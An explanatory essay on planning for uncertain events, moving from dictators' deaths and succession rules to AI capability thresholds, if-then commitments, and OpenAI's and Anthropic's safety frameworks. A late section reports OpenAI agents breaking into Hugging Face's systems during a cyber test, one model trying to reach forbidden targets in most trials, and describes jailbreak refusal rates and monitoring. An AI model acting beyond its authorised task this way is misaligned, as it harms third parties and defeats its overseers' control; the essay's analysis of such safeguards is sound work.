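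A life table is a better starting point than these averages for an old ruler. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, was 86 at the beginning of 2026. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023, gives a man of exactly 86 a 10.3% chance of dying within a year. Out of 100,000 boys born, 32,236 reach 86 and 16,023 reach 91, so an 86-year-old man's chance of dying within five years is 50%. The annual death rate rises with age, reaching 16% at 90. If it stayed at 10.3%, the five-year chance would be only 42%.

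Rulers probably have better doctors than the average American man. If Khamenei's death rate at each age was 30% below the table's, his five-year chance of dying was 39%. Rulers also leave office through irregular exits and removal by another state, at average rates that total 5.1% a year. Adding that to the unadjusted table gives a 62% chance of leaving within five years, which is probably too high for a man who had held power since 1989. Even so, anyone planning for the next five years had good reason to take the possibility of his departure seriously.

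### What happens when a dictator dies

A dictator's regime can survive his death. Geddes, Wright and Frantz distinguish three outcomes when an autocrat loses power. Someone from his own group may replace him, elected leaders may replace the group, or other autocrats may replace it. The regime survives only in the first case.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that death in office seldom brings regime change. They studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), their own summary of the article, compares these deaths with every other way in which autocrats left:

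| | Natural death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Mass protests were also much rarer after a natural death.

An earlier article by the same researchers, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, puts regime survival at 92% instead. It covers 79 deaths from 1946 to 2014 but doesn't state how long a regime had to last to count as surviving. The 87% is for survival "through the following year", according to a university press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). With 79 cases, the gap between the two figures is only about four regimes. Those four may have outlived the ruler but fallen within a year, though the two sets of cases may also differ slightly. For instance, the earlier article mentions Hugo Chávez of Venezuela,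 who died in 2013. The 87% is more useful for planning because it applies to a stated period.

The title of the earlier article is too strong. A survival rate of 87% means about ten regimes collapsed. Good Authority reports that 30% of those collapses led to democracy, which would be three cases.

### Why the comparison flatters natural deaths

Some of the contrast with other exits holds almost by definition. When a revolution overthrows a ruler and his regime together, the regime's fall is part of how he left. The 43% therefore doesn't show that a country would be twice as stable after its ruler's death as after another kind of exit.

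Someone deciding whether to prepare for a ruler's death needs to know how much riskier the following year is than an ordinary one. The same figures allow a rough estimate. In the first year after a natural death, 13% of regimes fell. Of those that survived that year, about 87% survived the next four, a loss of 3.3% a year. The first year therefore seems about four times as dangerous as the years after it. With only about ten collapses, the 95% interval for the first-year risk runs from about 7% to 22%.

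Dictators who die in office are also a selected group, because elites who badly want to be rid of a ruler often remove him before he dies. Good Authority reports that autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. The people around a dying dictator have so far chosen to support him and have privileges to protect, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor.

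The 87% survival rate applies to regimes whose ruler is about to die of natural causes, but it is too optimistic when the ruler is merely old, because he may lose power before he dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, looked at autocrats other than monarchs who had ruled for at least twenty years and were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Death in office was the most common exit, but it accounted for only 31% of cases, while protests removed 24% and coups 10%. Across all types of exit, the regime was still in place a year later in just 45% of cases. If regimes in this group also survived 87% of natural deaths, they survived only about 26% of the other exits. An adviser asked what will happen "when he goes" should therefore start from an estimate nearer 45% than 87%.

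Survival also varied with the type of regime. According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of those with strong parties or other institutions. The risk was also higher where there had been recent protests or coups. At these rates, if a ruler has a 50% chance of dying within five years, the chance that the ruler dies and the regime then collapses is 11% in a personalised dictatorship and 3% in an institutionalised one. The gap is similar to that between the founder's two boards, where a 20% chance of a split justified the plan and a 5% chance did not. But the rates are based on so few collapses that reclassifying two or three regimes would change them a lot.

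Whether a regime's collapse counts as harm depends on who is deciding, since its officials lose their positions but its prisoners may be released. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *After Putin* that repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-ruling autocrat leaves, even though democracy usually doesn't follow. Even when a regime survives the loss of its leader, harm can come too late for a five-year measure of stability to include it. After President Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast died in 1993, his successors used nationalism to gain support, and that nationalism helped cause a civil war in 2002.

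### Guinea and Tanzania

The gap between 22% and 6% suggests that institutions make successions safer, but most dictatorships have institutions of some kind. Meng notes in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008 autocrats had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time. Yet 44% of leadership changes in autocracies over the same period were not peaceful, meaning that the old ruler's exit or the new ruler's entry was irregular.

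Guinea and Tanzania illustrate how arranging a succession in advance can make a difference. After independence, each had a founding president, a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule. In 1984 Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died after an emergency flight to an American hospital. Before the politicians could agree on a successor, the army seized power under Colonel Lansana Conté, disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. In 1985 Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, retired and handed power to his chosen successor, and their party still governs.

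Meng attributes the difference to limits on the president. Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and to require that the vice-president take over if the president dies. Its presidents also kept the same vice-president long enough for other politicians to know who would be next. Guinea's constitution had no clear rule of succession, and Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half of his time in office. The defence ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. So when Touré died, nobody in the government had enough standing to take over.

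The two events were very different, though, because Nyerere was alive and could help his successor, while Touré died suddenly. A closer match to Touré's death came in March 2021, when President John Magufuli of Tanzania died in office and his vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him as the constitution required. That supports Meng's explanation, although by then Tanzania also had decades of practice at changing presidents.

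A written rule is not always necessary, either. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power should have gone to the chairman of the Senate under the constitution. The prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead, and two months later the political system was intact. Agreement among powerful people on a successor seems to have mattered more than following the rule. Meng similarly argues that institutions in general restrain a ruler only if they give other people real power.

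### The crown-prince problem

Giving a successor real power creates a danger for the ruler. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock developed the idea in his 1987 book *Autocracy*. A ruler who names an heir shows everyone whose favor to seek. The heir gains a following and a motive to take power early, since the ruler might choose someone else. Naming an heir therefore makes a vacancy less harmful but may also make it more likely.

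Naming nobody has its own danger. In the model used by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, supporters stay loyal because they expect to keep their privileges, and a dead ruler can't provide any. Let h be the chance that the ruler lives through the next period, and g the chance that a supporter keeps his place under a new ruler. A loyal supporter's chance of keeping his place is

h + (1 − h)g,

because he is safe if the ruler lives and has to take his chances if the ruler dies. If he defects to a rival who wins, his chance is g. The difference is h(1 − g), so the ruler's advantage shrinks in proportion to his chance of survival.

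The same model can show what an heir does. Suppose that an outsider would keep only 10% of the ruler's supporters, but that a named heir from the inner circle would keep 80%. The ruler's advantage, in percentage points, is then:

| Ruler's chance of survival | Heir | Advantage over an outsider | Advantage over the heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 86 | – |
| 95% | Named | 89 | 19 |
| 50% | None | 45 | – |
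| 50% | Named | 80 | 10 |

An heir protects a sick ruler very well against outsiders, because the ruler's supporters no longer have to fear his death. But an heir also makes the ruler easier to replace, because supporters would do almost as well if they put the heir in power today. Whether the protection outweighs this risk depends on whether the heir is willing to wait.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the part of the theory about health. They classified the causes of death of 1,048 leaders who died within ten years of leaving office, assuming that insiders would have noticed a chronic disease but not an acute one. They found that leaders who were expected to die soon were much more likely to be overthrown, especially in systems with small coalitions. Economic growth improved under sick leaders, which counts against the objection that they lost power because they governed badly and fits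 the idea that they were spending more to keep their supporters. The study's weak point is that the researchers inferred what insiders knew from how the leader eventually died.

This finding also makes a ruler's health a poor signal for when to start planning a succession. A ruler has good reason to hide an illness, since supporters who learn of it may desert him. Karimov's government tried to treat his health as a state secret, and rumours that he was gravely ill appeared only weeks before his death.

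### Whether naming an heir is worth the risk

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *After Putin* describes three rulers who lost power after people came to believe that they had chosen an heir. Hosni Mubarak's plan for his son to succeed him angered part of Egypt's elite before the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to an ally in 2019 and kept control of the security council, but his successor forced him out of that post in January 2022. These cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is, because successions that go to plan attract little attention.

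Larger comparisons support having a succession rule. In *Countering Coups*, Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that dictators with established succession rules were less likely to face coups. They argue that a rule gives some of the elite more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes a conspiracy harder to organise. In *Delivering Stability*, Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell compared 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs in states that practised primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. An eldest son is usually much younger than his father, so he has time to wait, and he doesn't have to fear that the king will choose someone else.

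Neither comparison proves that a succession rule would make an insecure ruler safer, because rulers who are already secure may find it easier to adopt such rules and get people to respect them. Primogeniture also differs from choosing a colleague of the ruler's own age, who may not live long enough to inherit.

The figures for personalised and institutionalised dictatorships can show how much extra danger an heir could create before he did more harm than good. Suppose that a ruler has a 5% yearly chance of dying, and that a clear succession cuts the chance of collapse after his death from 22% to 6%. This generously assumes that succession arrangements explain the whole gap. The yearly chance of death followed by collapse then falls from 1.1% to 0.3%. If naming the heir also causes ousters, and these bring down the regime 57% of the time, as other exits do, then raising the yearly chance of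 an ouster by 1.4 percentage points cancels the benefit. If the heir takes over smoothly after an ouster and the chance of collapse is 6%, the increase would have to exceed 13 percentage points to do more harm than good.

The ruler's own calculation is different because he bears the extra risk while he is alive, and most of the benefit comes after he is dead. A country may therefore need a succession plan that its ruler has good reason to refuse.

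### Iran

Iran had named an heir before. In 1985 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that elects the supreme leader, designated Hossein-Ali Montazeri to succeed Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic. Montazeri criticised the regime's executions of prisoners, and Khomeini dismissed him in March 1989. Khomeini died that June, and the assembly chose Khamenei the next day. The succession worked without a designated heir because an institution with the authority to choose a leader was ready to act.

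Khamenei avoided naming an heir in public for more than three decades. During the war with Israel in June 2025, press reports said that he had given the assembly a shortlist of three clerics in case he was killed. A private shortlist is a reasonable response to the crown-prince problem, since none of the three can be sure of the post and the public doesn't know whom to court. But it leaves the assembly to choose among them in the middle of a crisis.

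A wartime attack killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the war that had prompted the reported shortlist. His son Mojtaba, who was reportedly not on that list, became supreme leader. The life table had put Khamenei's chance of dying within a year at 10%, but that figure did not account for the risk of a foreign attack. Preparing for his death made sense whatever the cause, but a plan would have failed if it relied on a long illness to give warning or on all the other senior officials being safe.

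The regime's chance of surviving the year after his death depends on the reference class. It was 87% if a killing in war is like a natural death, and 43% if it is like other exits from power. Weighting the two classes equally gives 65%, but that figure mainly reflects doubt about which class is right.

His death was arguably close to a natural one. The regime's elite had kept him in power for 36 years and still had privileges to protect when he died. Unlike in a coup, his death didn't result from a split among them. However, war differs from a natural death because it can also kill the people who would manage a succession, and the enemy may keep trying to destroy the regime after the ruler dies.

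Removal by another state is a small class and doesn't fit well, though it seems a more obvious one. Goemans and colleagues count only 72 cases, and their example is a successful invasion. An invader with troops in the capital can install a new government, but when an attacker kills a ruler from a distance, the survivors choose the successor.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), a study of assassinations, deals with selection better than the study of natural deaths does. It compares successful with failed attempts on the lives of world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so countries where the leader died should otherwise resemble countries where he survived. The study found that successful assassinations of autocrats led on average to lasting moves towards democracy. This is consistent with the record of natural deaths, since rulers whom people try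 to kill may face more opposition than rulers who die naturally. It is much less clear whether an autocrat's death would have the same effect in a country under foreign attack, because an attack can also rally people around the government.

The appointment of Khamenei's son initially kept power within the regime, which is some evidence for the more stable classes. But choosing a successor is only the first step, and Iran cannot count as a survival on the one-year measure before 2027, or on the five-year measure before 2031.

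### Deaths and successions in companies

Companies have boards, courts and shareholders, so directors can replace a chief executive without a coup. There are also far more companies than dictatorships, which lets economists look for natural experiments. But companies usually change their chief executive for a reason, so if profits fall afterwards, the trouble may have begun before the change.

Deaths and illnesses help with this problem because a company's financial results seldom cause them. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide compared young Norwegian companies whose founders died with similar companies whose founders lived, and found that a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied hospital stays by the chief executives of Danish companies. Profitability fell while chief executives were in hospital, particularly in growing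 firms and family-controlled ones, but hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect.

A succession plan would prevent only part of this harm, since a founder may have skills and contacts that no successor can replace. The Norwegian companies were also young, and an established firm probably depends less on one person.

A plan can also name the wrong successor. In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen and colleagues asked whether Danish companies did worse when a relative of the departing chief executive took over. A direct comparison with outside successors would be misleading, because families may keep control of some kinds of company and not others. So they used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is a matter of chance. Families were more likely to keep the post when that child was a boy. The researchers estimated that family succession reduced companies'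 return on assets by at least four percentage points. This estimate applies to companies whose choice depended on having a son, so it doesn't show that every family successor does badly.

This gives the founder's directors a reason to aim for more than agreement. Naming her eldest child might prevent the 50 million loss from a split but still leave the firm less profitable for years. Primogeniture has the same weakness in a monarchy, since it settles who will rule regardless of ability.

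Direct evidence on succession plans is harder to interpret. Boards that plan carefully for a vacancy probably also monitor their managers carefully and borrow less rashly, so their companies would do better after a sudden departure even if the plan had no effect. A convincing study would need cases in which it was close to random which boards had a plan when the chief executive died.

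## Dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

Life tables gave a rough chance that Khamenei would die within five years. Nobody has such a table for when an AI system will first be able to do a particular kind of serious damage, because few earlier technologies are similar enough to compare. For years, people who disagreed about the danger argued by analogy instead.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2014 four scientists, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked readers of The Independent to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, said that nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that people were treating AI in more or less that way.

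Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, offered a rival comparison in 2015. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that we haven't even landed on the planet yet.

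Ng allowed that an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he disputed that this had a real chance of happening within the decision window and that anyone yet knew of a precaution that would work. The alien analogy assumes a date of arrival. It is a good answer to someone who accepts that the aliens are coming and wants to wait until they land, but it gives no reason to believe the message that they are coming.

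Russell answered Ng directly in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, arguing that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin preparing. Suppose a defence could take anything from 10 to 60 years to build, with every length equally likely. Starting in 2019 would give an 80% chance of finishing in time, and starting in 2039 would give a 40% chance.

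The asteroid also has an arrival date, as do the aliens in Russell's 2019 book, who according to Time are 30 to 50 years away. But Russell had a separate reason to expect dangerous AI sooner than a crowded Mars, because researchers were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. This seems right, though it doesn't show how soon dangerous AI would arrive. Ng's doubt about precautions was harder to answer in 2015, since a defence designed for the wrong kind of machine might be useless.

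Ng's timescale now looks much too long for dangerous capabilities in general. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that one of its models could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. A model can do that without being evil, so the announcement doesn't strictly refute Ng, but such a model can hurt people either way. There is also plenty of useful work to do. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), Ng himself now says that engineers have important work ahead to "corral the AI systems".

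Andrew Ng still rejects warnings that AI could cause extinction, as he did at a US Senate forum in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He thinks companies encourage such fears to get publicity, impress investors and persuade regulators to block free competing models. Companies may have those motives, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. His comparison with aircraft is a better argument. Engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and he expects the same with AI. In 2015 he mainly disputed the timing, but he now disputes that failures will lead to catastrophe.

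Repeated repair works as long as people survive each failure and can learn from it. NDTV Profit reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. At a constant rate, 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year. No record exists to check his estimate against, but it includes both a probability and a time frame, which neither analogy did.

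### What an if-then commitment promises

People who disagree about dates may still agree about what to do if a dangerous capability appears. An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer or a government to apply stated safeguards if a model shows a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained how one would work in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. His main example is about chemical and biological weapons:

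1. Name the capability. The model can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise.
2. Test each model to see how close it is to this capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.
3. Apply the safeguards. The developer offers the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and stores it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.
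4. Delay if the safeguards aren't ready. Until they are, the developer doesn't release the model or even keep a copy.

The 10% in this example is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the risk to society also depends on how many people try. With one attempt every five years, an attack would succeed about once in fifty years. If there were ten attempts a year, one would succeed each year on average. Karnofsky also notes that tight controls on materials, such as manufactured DNA, might stop even a well-advised attacker. The harm from a model that crosses the threshold therefore depends on other conditions, as does the harm from the founder's departure.

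In the most informative test, researchers would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers can set novices a task of similar difficulty with a harmless germ. They can also have a human expert advise novices by chat to learn which steps need the most help, then build quicker tests around those steps. The easiest method, and the most common when he wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

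Easy tests like these are much better at ruling a capability out than at showing that a model has it. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 5% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. A model that has it passes an easy test 99% of the time, and one that lacks it passes 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops below 0.1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 12%. Suppose it then passes a harder test, which capable models pass 95% of the time and others 10%. If errors on the two tests are independent, the chance rises to 55%.

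Karnofsky therefore recommends that the developer leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is near. The width of the buffer should depend mainly on lead time. For example, if models gain ten points a year on some scale of ability, the developer tests them every three months, and safeguards take six months to prepare, a model could gain 7.5 points between one test and the day that safeguards begun at the next test are ready. If tests can also understate a model's ability by three points, the developer should start preparing once a model scores within 10.5 points of the threshold. Tests can easily understate ability because better instructions, extra training or new tools may bring out skills that the testers missed.

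*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) added the limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show that it does. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold.

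Karnofsky's criteria for choosing thresholds resemble the premises missing from the argument that something will happen eventually. The capability must plausibly lead to harm, and it must be one that might appear relatively soon. The damage must be very high, such as a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult or slow to put in place, since a developer can apply easy ones as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. His candidates include helping a state's hackers and automating AI research itself. He gives fraud as an example of a harm that might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became too large. In such cases he would rely on the same process of repair that Ng expects to work generally.

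### Why Karnofsky did not ask for an immediate halt

Karnofsky didn't favour thresholds because he thought there was plenty of time. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or of some similar outcome, somewhere between 10% and 90% if people developed very advanced AI soon and without a change of course. If it were up to him, the whole world would pause, possibly for decades. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

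He worried about the kind of pause that campaigners would actually get. If only some countries paused, researchers might move to the others. A ban on large training runs might leave people free to improve their methods and stockpile chips, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. A loosely enforced ban might also drive the most cautious people out of the field. He thought a pause ordered by one American president and likely to be reversed by the next would be bad, but a law with broad public support would probably be good even without international enforcement. He had little confidence in either judgment.

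An if-then commitment might also attract more supporters. Suppose the safeguards would cost a developer 100 million. Someone who thinks the capability has a 5% chance of appearing in the next five years would expect the commitment to cost 5 million, plus the tests. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% would expect it to cost 80 million and consider the money well spent. Both could sign the commitment, whereas an immediate halt would impose its full cost whether or not the capability appeared.

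This reconciles only people who disagree about when the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks a capable model would do little harm has no reason to promise expensive safeguards, no matter how far off he thinks the capability is. Ng accepts that agents need better security, so he might agree to some safeguards, but probably not to a pause based on fear of extinction.

The more serious problem is that, by Karnofsky's own estimates, a trigger could come too late. He thought that a modest increase in scale might produce models capable of catastrophe, and that adequate security could take years to build, so the warning time could be much shorter than the lead time. Choosing thresholds over an immediate halt still makes sense if a halt was very unlikely. For example, a halt that would remove all of the risk but had a 5% chance of adoption would remove 5% of it on average, while thresholds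 that would remove only a fifth of the risk but had a 50% chance of adoption would remove 10%.

### Acting when nobody can rule it out

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities by level, in December 2023. Its record since then shows what a developer may do when the evidence is incomplete:

| Date | OpenAI's decision | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry | Refusals of suspicious requests, and expert review of some of them |
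| February 2026 | Treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | Cyber safeguards, which it strengthens with each later launch |
| 7 August 2026 | Says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Stricter security and monitoring, and a pause in internal work that doesn't comply |
| 1 September 2026 | Designates Astra, later GPT-6 Astra, as Critical | Advanced cyber abilities available only to a group of testers at first |

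OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied safeguards as a precaution. It later did the same for a version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing ChatGPT agent without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that the model was dangerous.

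The cost-loss rule shows when such a decision is sensible. Suppose safeguards cost 20 million until better tests are ready, and would prevent an expected loss of 1 billion if the model has the capability. They are worth applying if the chance that it does is above 2%. In the earlier example, a model that passed the easy test had a 12% chance of having the capability, so the developer should apply the safeguards even though the model probably lacks it. The developer should not apply them to a model that failed the test, because its chance was below 0.1%.

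"Cannot rule out" is too weak a standard on its own. Karnofsky thinks developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so a developer that applied the phrase literally would have to treat every model as dangerous. OpenAI had positive evidence when it used the phrase in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), since internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances and experts had examined the results. Even a rough probability would have made the announcement more useful, because 3% and 60% both fit the phrase but justify very different precautions.

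A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level 25 days after finding that it could not rule this out. If it had waited for that conclusion before tightening its security, staff would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under the old controls.

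Outside reactions to the 2025 decision were mixed. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive proof. A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it claimed to have met the security standard it sets for High models. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly prove such a claim false.

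### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models, while taking a test of cyber ability. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it designated Critical, wasn't involved, so any model that was involved had been rated High at most. OpenAI had given that rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading earlier model.

The High threshold had therefore already triggered safeguards. OpenAI later tested them and concluded that the ones in its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, the protection existed before the harm but wasn't in force where the harm began. However, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and has an obvious interest in the result.

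Karnofsky's weapons example would have left the same gap, because it covers only people who misuse a released model or steal one. In July the danger came from a model acting beyond its authorised task while the developer still had it. Testing makes this more likely, because testers trying to find the most a model can do may give it powerful tools and turn off the usual restrictions. The sensible rule is to secure each test for the capability level the model might have reached, even if the previous model was safe.

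OpenAI adopted something close to this after the break-in. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for more urgent work on safeguards at every stage of training. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run after new safety requirements were in place. It took these measures before Astra's release but after the harm to Hugging Face.

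The company also built a test modelled on the incident, with the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and tempting ways to cheat. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but its significance depends on the number of trials. By the rule of three, if there were no attempts in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% per task would give a 63% chance of at least one attempt in a thousand tasks. OpenAI therefore planned to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions after release and to stop anything that looked unauthorised.

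### What happens when a threshold is reached

Developers write their thresholds while the capability still seems some way off. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has a valuable product to release and may find that the wording allows more than people had thought. The frameworks Karnofsky described in 2024 left plenty of room for this. Google DeepMind, for example, promised that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release "or implement additional protocols".

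According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI's original framework let it release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged that safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The designation and the release are compatible if the safeguards make a very dangerous model moderately safe. But the decision then depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work, and the company judging that also wants to sell the model.

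Some of the evidence is public. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give someone a 51% chance of at least one answer. In practice, a trick that fails once may keep failing, and other safeguards can detect repeated attempts or block the answer. So the refusal rate alone can't show that the safeguards are sufficient.

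One proposed remedy for reinterpretation is to make if-then commitments retroactively, by asking what a careful developer would have promised in, say, 2020 and holding today's developers to that. Such a developer might have promised to stop if a model appeared to deceive its makers. Whether the model had really deceived anyone would then be irrelevant, because the promise was to stop when a model looked dangerous, without waiting for proof.

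This is a useful check on whether people have grown used to things that would once have alarmed them. It is weaker as a rule, because nobody made the promise and critics can word it so that today's models violate it. People in 2020 also knew less. If researchers have since shown that some alarming behaviour is harmless or easy to correct, it is reasonable to stop treating it as a trigger. But the developer should have to publish that evidence, and someone else should judge it.

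Anthropic made the clearest change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of safety measures that grew stricter as models became more capable, and the Carnegie Endowment primer describes the company's commitment to pause release and development when necessary to meet them. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally.

The main argument for dropping a pledge to pause is that pausing alone may achieve little. Suppose three developers together create a 3% chance of catastrophe each month, and the most careful one contributes only 0.5 percentage points. If that developer stops, the risk falls to 2.5%. If the other two then take on its customers and staff and their combined risk rises by a fifth, the total returns to 3%, and the most careful developer no longer has any influence at the frontier. Karnofsky anticipated this problem in 2024 and suggested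 that early commitments could include an escape clause, letting a developer stop complying if a competitor that had made no such commitment was close to building more capable models.

But an unconditional pledge makes a developer prepare. Anthropic said earlier that several of its teams had "to greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready for the next level in time. A developer that knows it can continue without those safeguards has less reason to pay for that hiring. Dropping a pledge also makes other promises less credible, including any future agreement in which each developer pauses because the others do. An escape clause written in advance does less damage to credibility, because outsiders can check whether its condition holds. Readers of *We're Not Ready* disagreed in 2023 about how clear Anthropic's conditions for pausing were, and one objected that they didn't say how long a pause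 would last or what would end it.

Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that success would probably require outside auditors and regulation. Regulation can make competitors pause together, which removes the best argument for abandoning the pledge. But if it covers only some developers, the others gain the advantage.

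### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator who slows AI development faces a conflict between safety and competition. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models this conflict with two promises. The risk ceiling limits the chance, in any month, of a catastrophe in which people irreversibly lose control of AI. The development deadline limits how late the lab may reach any level of capability, so that a rival doesn't overtake it.

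The lab divides its computing power among making models more capable, researching safety and serving customers. If F is the capability of its best model, the hazard rate per month is

[h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model with capability F, and it accumulates for as long as the model exists. F′ is the rate at which capability rises, and k(F) is the danger of each increase in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard. A pause stops the danger from further increases in capability but not the danger from the existing model.

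In Gan's main scenario, the lab starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, it takes 18 months to build one that surpasses top human experts at virtually every mental task, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The deadline allows another 12 months, for a total of 30. The ceiling on the hazard is 4.92% a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from merely having the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve that hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the lab's computing power in safety research, so the safety work takes at least 17 months. The lab also has to build the model within the 30 months.

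Nobody knows how productive safety research really is. If it were less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep both promises. Gan describes one that works down to 0.69:

- For the first 12 months the lab puts all of its computing power into safety research.
- It then follows the original 18-month path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of it to progress as fast as it originally would have with half.
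- The remaining seven-eighths go to safety research until the final model is finished.

The chance of catastrophe is then 8%. The two percentages assume different research productivities, 0.69 for the slower plan and 1 for full speed. Comparing them understates the slower plan's benefit, because full speed would be even more dangerous if research were less productive. Under the slower plan, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the lab can keep both promises with only seven and a half months of learning at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

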